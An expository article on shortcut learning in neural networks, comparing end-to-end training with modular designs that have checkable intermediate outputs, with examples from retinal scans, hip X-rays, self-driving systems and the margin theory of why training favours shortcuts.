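# Shortcut learning in end-to-end models, and modular designs with checkable intermediate steps

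## End-to-end models, modular designs and checkable steps

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to base their answers on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in their training examples. Such a model can score well in testing and then fail in a hospital or on a road where the cue is missing or means something else. The concern is greatest with end-to-end models, which engineers train as one piece from raw input to final answer, correcting only errors in that answer. The main alternative is a modular design, which splits the system into stages with defined jobs. Each stage passes the next an output of known meaning, such as a tissue map or a list of objects, which people or programs can check. Researchers in medicine, robotics, driving and language modelling have not yet settled how many shortcuts such checks catch or how much they reduce accuracy.

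### Training, loss and the held-out test

Nearly all the systems discussed here learn from labelled examples. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep learning*, describe the procedure for a program that sorts pictures. Someone collects a large set of pictures and labels each one as a house, car, person or pet. The program, a neural network, is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A function called the loss measures, as a single number, how far the network's output is from the label. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The training program changes all the weights slightly in those directions, takes the next small set of examples, and repeats until the loss stops falling.

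For a network that steers a car, the loss can be as simple as the squared difference between the network's steering command and the human driver's, averaged over n images:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a camera image, yᵢ is the driver's command at that moment, and f(xᵢ; w) is the command the network computes with weights w. The loss depends only on the driver's commands and the network's commands, so two networks that output the same commands have the same loss, even if one follows the lane markings and the other follows the shadow of the crash barrier.

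A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore use a held-out test, which measures the finished network on examples kept out of training. This shows whether the network works on new examples, but they come from the same source as the training examples, such as the same hospitals and scanners or the same roads.

### One eye scan, two designs

Optical coherence tomography builds a three-dimensional image of the retina from reflected near-infrared light. At Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, specialists use these scans to sort patients into four groups: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral, or observation only. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, automated this decision with both an end-to-end model and a modular design.

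The end-to-end network took the raw scan and returned a referral. It learned from scans paired with correct referrals, and training could correct it only when its referral was wrong.

Their modular system consists of two networks, which the team trained separately. A segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map, which assigns each point to one of 15 classes of anatomy, disease and image artefact. A classification network then predicts the referral decision from the map alone. To train the segmentation network, people marked tissues by hand on 877 scans, in only about three of the 128 slices of each. The trained segmentation network then mapped 14,884 scans, and the classification network learned to predict the known referral decisions from those maps. The team did not use referral errors to train the segmentation network. The two designs did not differ significantly in error rate,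 so the choice between them depends on other factors, above all that a clinician can open the map and compare it with the scan.

### Between the extremes

Separate training is the strictest form of modular design. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), a paper from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, defines the modular approach as breaking the system into parts that each have a "clear semantic meaning", then building each part by hand or by training. A part may itself be a small end-to-end model, as the segmentation network is. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixed interfaces let engineers secure or upgrade one part without securing the whole system again, but that this benefit shrinks when parts depend on each other in both directions. For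 example, a car's forecast of what other drivers will do may depend on its own plan, and the plan on the forecast. The behaviour can then be wrong even when every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

Joint training keeps the named stages but trains them together on the final error, so that a bad plan corrects the object detector as well as the planner. To keep the intermediate outputs readable, developers can add a loss for each. The driving model *UniTeD* (2026) minimises a weighted sum,

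L_total = λ_det L_det + λ_mot L_mot + λ_map L_map + λ_plan L_plan,

whose terms measure errors in detecting objects, predicting motion, mapping the road and planning the car's path. The weights λ set how much each kind of error counts. If λ_det were zero, nothing in training would tie the "detected objects" to real objects; the other errors alone would shape that output. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, makes the point generally: a designer can intend a module for vision, but nothing in end-to-end training forces it to learn that role and only that role. A detection loss goes some way towards enforcing the role. It does not enforce the "only".

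Another arrangement leaves the network unchanged and checks its output independently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that tests every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, though Waymo's model also has readable intermediate outputs. Such a test against knowledge of the field is a domain check. It suits driving because a planned path contains enough detail for a program to compute whether it runs into another car. The word "urgent" on a referral form contains far less information, so almost any check of it has to go back to the scan.

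### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Much of the dispute over end-to-end systems comes from different uses of the term. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) defines end-to-end driving by structure, as a self-contained system that maps sensor input directly to driving actions. Glasmachers defines end-to-end learning by training, as gradient-based learning applied to the whole system, including any modules. Singh (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning*, also sets a condition on training: the system must be "fully differentiable", meaning that corrections can flow from the output back to the input. *UniTeD* meets the training definitions but not a strict structural one, because it also outputs objects and a map.

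Statements about Waymo seem to conflict for this reason. In its 2026 post, the company warns against "pure end-to-end" networks that turn pixels into steering commands. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a model trained end-to-end controls Waymo's cars. Both can be true if "end-to-end" describes a training strategy rather than an architecture, which is how Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov uses it in the article: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "increasingly overloaded" and notes that many influential systems under that label keep structured intermediate representations.

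Theorists of language models use "end-to-end" in another sense. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a model generates a chain of steps before its answer, and "end-to-end" means that the learner trains on the correct answers without seeing the correct steps. For a broad class of models, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the chain when the steps are supplied. With answers alone, it can grow in proportion to that length.

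"Modular" has a similar problem. Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, use "modular training" for cutting a network into blocks and training each block locally. Nothing in that definition requires a block's output to mean anything to a person. Training and structure are separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | The final error trains the whole system | Each part has its own training |
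|---|---|---|
| No readable output before the answer | Scan-to-referral network of De Fauw and colleagues | Locally trained blocks, as in Duan and Príncipe |
| Readable outputs besides the answer | *UniTeD* | Scan-to-map-to-referral system of De Fauw and colleagues |

An end-to-end model in the strict sense belongs in the top left cell because its developers train it as one piece and supervise only the output. In these terms, *UniTeD* is a modular design with joint training.

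### What makes a step checkable

A readable output may still be impossible to check. Suppose the eye hospital's system passed on a "severity score" between 0 and 1. A clinician could read a score of 0.6, but couldn't check whether it was correct unless someone had defined what 0.6 means. The classes in the tissue map have fixed meanings, although De Fauw and colleagues point out that the tissue in some regions can't be identified with certainty from the image.

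Someone must also be able to judge the step without knowing the final answer. A specialist can compare the map with the scan without knowing the referral. A forecast that the patient will lose sight within a year has a definite meaning, but no one can check it until the outcome is known, so it offers no earlier chance to catch a mistake.

Finally, the later stage has to depend on the step. The classification network receives only the map, so if the map is right and the referral is wrong, the fault lies after the map. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that driving researchers value intermediate pictures for the same reason, since they can examine errors in the picture separately from errors in the driving model built on it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) observes that without intermediate outputs, it is hard to identify where an error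 began.

A component may depend only partly on the intermediate outputs that people can check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange readable objects and road elements along with learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers without individual names. Checking the objects therefore covers only part of what the next component receives. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) proposes a driving system in which perception and planning are trained together and engineers can translate the learned perception into a readable form to examine it. Even a faithful translation may leave out something that the planner uses.

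When an explanation is produced after a decision, the decision does not depend on it at all. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network has no readable step between image and command, and the company's researchers sought to explain the trained network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017). *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) summarises the aim as determining which elements of the road image most influence the steering. Such an analysis can be accurate and useful, but it is a claim about the network, so knowledge of roads is not enough to check it. Correcting the explanation would not change the steering command, whereas a clinician who finds a wrong patch in a tissue map could in principle correct the patch and run the referral network again.

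### From ALVINN to NVIDIA's steering network

The earliest driving network shows why engineers gave up intermediate steps despite their usefulness. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a coarser laser range image, and one number indicating whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Twenty-nine hidden units linked these to 45 outputs for directions from sharp left to sharp right. After 40 passes through 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, the network chose a direction within two output units of the correct one about 90% of the time on held-out pictures of the same kind.

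ALVINN drove the van 400 metres along a wooded campus path at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing system from another group at the university drove the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, on a faster computer. The conventional groups had needed many months of design and tuning to reach that performance. ALVINN's training took half an hour, because "the data, not the programmer" determined which image features mattered.

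Pomerleau already had to keep the network from learning a shortcut. The network also had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was a number indicating which had been true in the previous image. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so copying the input would nearly always have given the right answer. Pomerleau therefore set that input to random values early in training, until the network had learned to use the image.

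Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that better techniques soon cut training to under five minutes of watching a human driver. It took longer to understand what a network had learned. According to Scientific American, when one of Pomerleau's networks went wrong at a bridge, only extensive testing of its responses revealed that it had been using grassy roadsides to judge the direction of the road.

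In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA revived the approach with far more data and computing power. An earlier project, DAVE, had driven a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley and averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. The NVIDIA team recorded about 72 hours of road driving and paired each image with the driver's steering command. They then trained a nine-layer network, later called PilotNet, to minimise the squared error between its commands and the driver's. To teach it to recover from drifting, they added shifted and rotated views, paired with commands that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

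The labels took almost no work to collect because the car recorded its own steering, and nobody had to mark lanes or other cars or write rules about them. Bojarski and colleagues also expected better driving in the long run. People choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because they are easy to interpret, which does not guarantee the best overall performance. Hand-designed interfaces also lose information. In an example from Kapse (2026), *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, an object detector that passes on only a box and a class label drops the context of the scene.

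The NVIDIA team showed the network's internal activity for two pictures as evidence that it had found sensible features by itself. The outline of an unpaved road stood out in one, and a forest without a road produced mostly noise. This shows that the network contains information about the road's outline, but not that the steering depends on the outline rather than on something beside it. The team also wrote that they could not cleanly separate the parts that extract features from the parts that steer.

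In the same month Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua granted that end-to-end training needs no labels for sub-modules, but argued that it can need far more data overall. To confirm that a whole system fails at most once in 1/ε cases, testers need on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer they would probably see no failure at all. Now suppose that an accident requires T separate parts to fail together, with individual failure rates p₁ to p_T, and that earlier failures raise the chance of the next by at most a factor c. Then

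P(accident) ≤ cᵀ · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T.

With three parts that each fail once in a million cases and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 in 10¹⁸, and testers need only enough data to measure the one-in-a-million rates. The bound is this low only if c stays small. Two detectors that learned from the same skewed data may miss the same rare vehicle, in which case they fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

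## What a shortcut is

Pomerleau's network steered well while grass bordered the road but went wrong at a bridge. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual definition of this kind of decision rule, which it calls a shortcut. A shortcut does well on a held-out test but fails on data that differ from the training data in a way the intended rule would handle. Identifying one therefore requires two test results and a statement of which rule the developers intended.

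### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right, so nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended feature. The network does well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes are elsewhere, it does no better than guessing, because it learned the locations.

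The paper sorts decision rules into four nested classes. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The second contains only the rules that solve the training examples, and the third only those that also pass a held-out test. The innermost contains the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but is not the intended rule.

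| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Look the picture up among memorised ones | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Use the location | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Use the shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

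Counting pixels is also a shortcut, but a network that counts pixels still passes the test with moved shapes. So passing one test on changed data doesn't show that a network has learned the intended rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts a similar idea into probabilities. Let y be the answer, c the stable feature and s some other cue. The cue is spurious if

P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c) in training, but P(y | c, s) = P(y | c) in use.

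In words, the cue s adds information about the answer during training and none afterwards. Shortcut learning means that the model relies on s. This version suits X-rays, where some fractures don't show. A cue such as the scanner can then provide information that isn't visible in the bones, and a model that uses it will score higher on the held-out test than a model that follows the intended rule. The formula does not cover the stars and moons, because there the shape already determines the answer and the location adds no information.

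### Neighbouring problems

Overfitting is the second row of the table: the model has memorised its examples, and an ordinary held-out test catches it.

Unlike a shortcut, random error follows no particular cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) separates the two in robots that follow instructions given in words. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another. A robot that attempts the cue's task has taken the shortcut, and the paper reports how often this happens. Dropping the object while attempting the instructed task is an ordinary failure.

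Not every definition keeps these apart. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Some researchers define shortcuts by failure on changed data, others by the absence of a causal link, and others by sensitivity to tiny, deliberate changes in the input. Li and colleagues propose a measure based on pairs of examples. Suppose a network must say whether a red or green digit is below five. Their "shortcut bias" for colour then works out as

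½ [P(same answer | same colour, different class) + P(different answers | different colour, same class)].

A network that uses only the colour scores 1, and one that uses only the digit scores 0. A network that guesses evenly scores about ½, so a score near ½ could mean either partial reliance on colour or guessing.

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data, whereas a shortcut is a property of a model, so either can occur without the other. For example, a dirty lens can ruin the accuracy of a model that has no shortcut, and a model can rely on a shortcut for years in a hospital where nothing changes.

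In the causal sense, a confounder is a factor that influences two others and so makes them vary together. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a bird's anatomy, which determines both where the bird lives and whether people class it as a waterbird, and so links water in the background to the label. The survey recommends keeping "confounder" for such common causes, since many machine-learning papers use the word for the shortcut cue itself. A shortcut doesn't need a common cause. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and a network can use the drain to recognise the disease even though the drain is a consequence of it.

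Social bias and shortcut learning overlap only partly. Most nurses are women, and people can object to an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman even if they find no test that the model fails. Many shortcuts, such as relying on the location of a star, have no social content.

### Spurious correlations that do no harm

A dataset can contain a misleading cue that the trained model ignores. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue that a spurious correlation becomes a shortcut only when it is easier for the model to learn than the stable feature. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. The average depth was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for pictures of coats and dresses, and 6.8 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

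The researchers then stacked two pictures into one, like a domino. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly, and the bottom half counted as the stable feature. After training, the researchers tested the network with the top half blanked out. With clothes at the bottom and the harder photographs on top, the network still reached 99% accuracy, so it had learned the clothes. With the easier digits on top, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance. The top half was equally predictive in both cases, so predictive power alone cannot explain the difference.

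How hard a shortcut is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a white patch whose position reveals the label. A network that is sensitive to position learns the patch, while one that ignores position can't use it.

The word "only" in their claim is probably too strong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that models sometimes learn a spurious cue that is no easier than the relevant one, and that they tend to prefer the cue with less noise. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) finds that how reliably a cue predicts the label early in training also matters. Ease of learning helps predict which cues a network will learn, but it doesn't belong in the definition of a shortcut.

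### How datasets acquire shortcuts

**Merging sources.** Developers often collect the examples for each label from a different place. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a dataset for training detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its real photographs are JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, while its generated pictures are PNG files, which keep every pixel. When the researchers compressed the generated pictures as JPEGs, detectors began to classify them as real. Compression might also have erased the marks that a generator leaves, so the researchers repeated the test on real photographs in PNG format, which have no such marks. One detector classified 80% of these as real before compression, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, which showed that it relied partly on JPEG traces.

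Picture size also distinguished the real pictures from the generated ones. Removing both differences from the training data raised the accuracy of two detectors by more than 11 percentage points on pictures from generators that were not in the training data. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) warns that the same mismatch in file formats can distort results when training and test data share it. Medical researchers run the same risk when they take scans of sick patients from one collection and scans of healthy people from another, as some did for COVID-19.

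**Devices and markers that accompany a diagnosis.** Even a single collection of images can contain objects that tend to appear with one label. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, studied a public archive in which 46% of the harmless skin lesions had a coloured calibration patch beside them and none of the cancers did. When they pasted such patches into pictures of cancers, their classifier labelled significantly more of the cancers harmless. Chest drains have a similar effect. Murali and colleagues' network for finding collapsed lungs did far better on patients who already had a drain than on those without one, whom a doctor would most want it to find.

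*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) uses 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. From the image alone, the paper's models identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only hospital records, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

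To find out what the image model relied on, the team built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike:

| Patients with and without fractures matched by | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Those plus body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these plus hospital records | 0.52 |

Matching leaves the fractures in place, so a model that detected them should have kept most of its score. The last result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which makes it indistinguishable from guessing. Matching by age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

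The model was weak, however. The team took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per X-ray, and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers. The scanner accounted for more of the variation in most of those numbers than any other recorded variable, so information about fine cracks may have disappeared before the classifier was trained. The training set also had only 572 images with fractures, and a program had inferred the labels from clinical notes. The study shows that a respectable score can come entirely from the circumstances of a scan, but a network trained end to end on better data might not have learned the same rule.

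Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on a system built by Gale and colleagues in Australia. One network finds the hip joint and crops the X-ray to it, and a second looks for a fracture in the crop. The system's AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. The crop is an intermediate step that anyone can compare with the X-ray, and it removes the edges of the image, where hospital markers often sit. But it's unclear how much of the difference between the two systems' results the crop explains, because Gale's team also had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures, sharper pictures and more carefully made labels, and there were fewer variables to match on.

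**Labels that record decisions.** A label can record what someone decided when the developers wanted to know what was true. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that became biased towards men. Deleting names would not have solved the problem, because the model could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. The labels showed whom people had favoured, rather than who would do the job well. Testing the tool against decisions from another office would not expose the bias if recruiters there shared it. That would require a different kind of label, such as later performance at work.

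Predicting court decisions raises a related problem, because the text a model reads may already reveal the decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines models that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunals. Its audit flagged 200 three-word phrases, 4% of the features available to the model, as procedural wording that gives away the outcome. These phrases are not available to a lawyer who wants a forecast before the hearing.

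### Three hard cases

Cows stand on grass more often than on beaches, so a network that recognises them by their pasture has learned a real correlation. If its task is to recognise the animal, it has still learned a shortcut, because the background doesn't determine whether an animal is a cow. Geirhos and colleagues also mention the reverse error, in which a network can label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. If the task were to map habitats instead, the network should rely on the background, because the animal would be an unreliable cue.

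Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The type of scanner then carries real information about the patient. Badgeley and colleagues would let a model use this information if it works alone. But if the model advises a radiologist who already knows that the patient is very ill, the same evidence may be counted twice. They simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the radiologist cannot tell how much of the score is new information. Even a model that works alone depends on how the hospital uses its scanners, and its scores will be misleading if staff start using the portable one for everyone.

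Context can be a reliable predictor without being a cause. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious because changing the tide would not change the light, but a model could still predict tides from brightness reasonably well. Under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, relying on brightness becomes a shortcut only when the model has to work where brightness no longer tracks the tide, such as under street lamps.

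A correlation can also hold widely and still mislead in individual cases. Bell and Wang point out that online abuse often targets minorities, so words such as "gay" correlate with abuse. A filter that relies on these words will block harmless posts in which people use them to describe themselves.

### Who decides which rule was intended

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". To learn how researchers make that judgement in practice, Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reason or reasons each paper gave for calling a correlation bad.

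| Complaint about the correlation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold on new data | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

The standard statistical meaning, in the last row, is therefore the rarest. Often several complaints fit a single case. One well-known network detected pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. The network could use the token because its position differed between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, it misleads the network at a new hospital, no physician would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

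In other cases the complaints conflict. Developers who want a system to outperform doctors can't reject a cue merely because doctors don't use it, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that medicine may call for better-than-human performance. The most common complaint, that a rule fails on new data, is also incomplete. Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify which new data a rule should work on, and no rule works on all conceivable data. Someone has to decide whether a fracture detector must work with another scanner, in another country or on children's bones.

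Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends more on the expectations of developers and users than on the data. They are right that people choose the standard, but whether a model meets it is a matter of fact. If a detector is supposed to find fractures whatever the scanner, an AUC of 0.52 on matched patients is a failure. The difficulty is that developers usually choose the standard alone, and often only after something has gone wrong. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that parties with different interests, including the intended users, should define the tests. A modular design requires part of the decision to be made before training, because someone has to decide then that a referral should depend on a map of the tissues.

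## Why training prefers the shortcut

The shortcuts in the hip X-rays and in the pictures of stars and moons need different explanations. In the X-rays, the scanner could add information, so using it could lower the loss. In the pictures of stars and moons, location added no information beyond shape, so a lower loss can't explain why the network used it.

### When the shortcut adds information

Suppose a hospital has many X-rays with no visible fracture, half from a portable scanner and half from a fixed one. A fracture is in fact present in 6% of the patients on the portable scanner and 1% of the others. A model that looks only at the bone does best by giving every patient a risk of 3.5%. Its average log-loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no questions that heavily penalises confident mistakes, is 0.152. A model that also recognises the scanner can give each group its own risk, which lowers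 the loss to 0.141. The gain is small, but training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so a flexible network with enough data will tend to learn to use the scanner.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily prevent this. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as the shortest available description of its training labels. The description consists of a rule plus corrections wherever the rule predicts poorly:

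total length = L(rule) + N · D(rule)

L is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example compared with the best possible predictor. A complicated rule pays for itself only when there are enough examples. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Rule | L | D | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
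|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Stable feature | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Every cue, including the source of each example | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

With these numbers, the stable feature gives the shortest description between 2,250 and 40,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, using colour as a simple cue and a large set of watermarks, different for each source, as a complicated one. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched which feature they relied on, as the theory predicts. By the same reasoning, more X-rays from the same hospitals might stop a model from relying on a crude marker and later lead it to recognise each scanner by the fine grain of its images.

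### When the stable feature is enough

In many tasks the input fully determines the label. A person's hair colour is visible in a photograph, so a classifier for blond hair needs no help from the person's sex. To find out why models still use such cues, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an artificial task in which each example is a list of 300 numbers:

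x = [B·z, y, δ]

Here y is the correct answer, +1 or −1 with equal probability. It appears in the input as the second number, so a model that copied that number would always be right. The shortcut z equals y in 90% of the examples and −y in the rest, and the factor B = 10 makes it ten times as large as the stable feature. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are noise unrelated to the answer.

The team trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, on 1,000 such examples. They tested it on 1,000 others in which z agreed with y only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than chance. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then the training loss was around one billionth, so the model had not got stuck at a poor fit to the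 training data.

The model was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the answer, and about 30% accurate on the exceptions. Yet it had got all of the roughly 100 exceptions in the training data right. It had memorised them by their noise, which doesn't help with new exceptions that have different noise.

Part of the explanation is a head start. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear model of this kind learns the shortcut first:

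shortcut strength × (2 × agreement − 1) > stable feature's strength

In the example, the left side is 10 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 8 and the right side is 1. But a head start alone wouldn't explain why the stable feature never caught up in 50,000 passes, so Puli and colleagues looked at the solution that training approaches in the long run.

### Why the largest margin favours the shortcut

The linear model's score is a weighted sum,

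score = w_z·B·z + w_y·y + w_δ·δ,

and its answer is the sign of the score. (The last term is itself a sum, with one weight for each noise number.) The margin is y times the score. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the score moves further onto the correct side of zero. The log-loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero.

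Training therefore continues to change the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly, because doubling all the weights doubles all the margins and lowers the loss further. The weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle. Puli and colleagues build on an established theorem that identifies these proportions for linear models trained on data that a linear rule can classify perfectly. They are the proportions of the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This is called the max-margin solution because, for weights of a given overall size, these proportions make the smallest margin as large as possible.

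Training favors a small sum of squared weights, and the stable feature requires a larger sum than the shortcut does. Used alone, the stable feature needs w_y = 1, so the sum is 1. A shortcut that is B times larger needs a weight of only 1/B, so the sum is 1/B², but it gives each exception a margin of −1.

A model can use noise to correct the exceptions with only small weights. For example, consider 10 exceptions, with 10,000 noise numbers per example and B = 100. Each example's noise forms a pattern that hardly resembles any other. The noise weights can be set to 0.0002 times the sum of the ten exceptions' patterns, each multiplied by its correct answer. Each exception's pattern then matches its own contribution to the weights in all 10,000 places, which raises its margin by about 2, from −1 to 1. Any other example matches only by chance, and its margin typically shifts by about 0.06. The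 squared weights sum to about 0.004 for the noise and 0.0001 for the shortcut. Slightly increasing both sets of weights makes up for the chance shifts, and the total remains far below 1.

A model that relies mainly on the stable feature could also save weight by memorising noise, so the comparison with 1 isn't quite fair. Theorem 1 in the paper covers all such mixtures. For n training examples, of which k are exceptions, and inputs with d numbers, it requires n to exceed a fixed minimum and

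- k < n/10, so the shortcut is right more than 90% of the time;
- d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n), so there is enough noise to memorise the exceptions cheaply;
- B > C₂ · √(d/k), so the shortcut is large enough to be cheap.

C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. Under these conditions, B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), so the shortcut contributes more to the score than the stable feature does. For a new exception, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the model predicts the wrong label unless the noise happens to offset the shortcut's larger contribution. Accuracy on exceptions is then at most 50%.

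The theorem's conditions are very demanding. The constants in the proof put C₁ above five million, so with 1,000 examples the theorem applies only with more than 40 million noise numbers for each exception. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment with 300 numbers, which is separate evidence that the effect also occurs on a far smaller scale. The theorem and the experiment are both evidence against the common view that models learn shortcuts because they have more weights than training examples. The model in the experiment had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, and a corollary extends the theorem to models with fewer weights than examples.

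The usual way to reduce memorising is to penalise large weights. Puli and colleagues tried this on inputs of 800 numbers each. The best penalty setting gave about 50% test accuracy, and heavier penalties lowered it, as expected if the stable feature is the one that needs a large weight. A two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 examples stayed below 50%.

### Equal margins as a remedy

A model that uses only the stable feature has the same margin on every example, while one that uses the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut agrees with the answer. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed training for equal margins. Their second theorem shows that when there are more training examples than numbers in each input, a linear model in their task with the same margin on every training example puts zero weight on the shortcut and on all the noise. This holds because random noise cannot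 exactly cancel the shortcut's effect on so many examples at once.

They call losses that encourage equal margins margin control. One of them adds a penalty on the squared score, an idea that other researchers had introduced for a different reason:

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin)) + λ · score²

As the margin grows, the first term falls and the second, the penalty, rises. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. In the artificial task, the penalty raised test accuracy from below 50% to 100%.

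The gains on real data were smaller. The table shows accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handled worst, averaged over two runs:

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person's hair blond? | Sex | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| Is it a waterbird or a landbird? | Background | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Is the comment toxic? | Mention of a social group | 60.1% | 69.9% |

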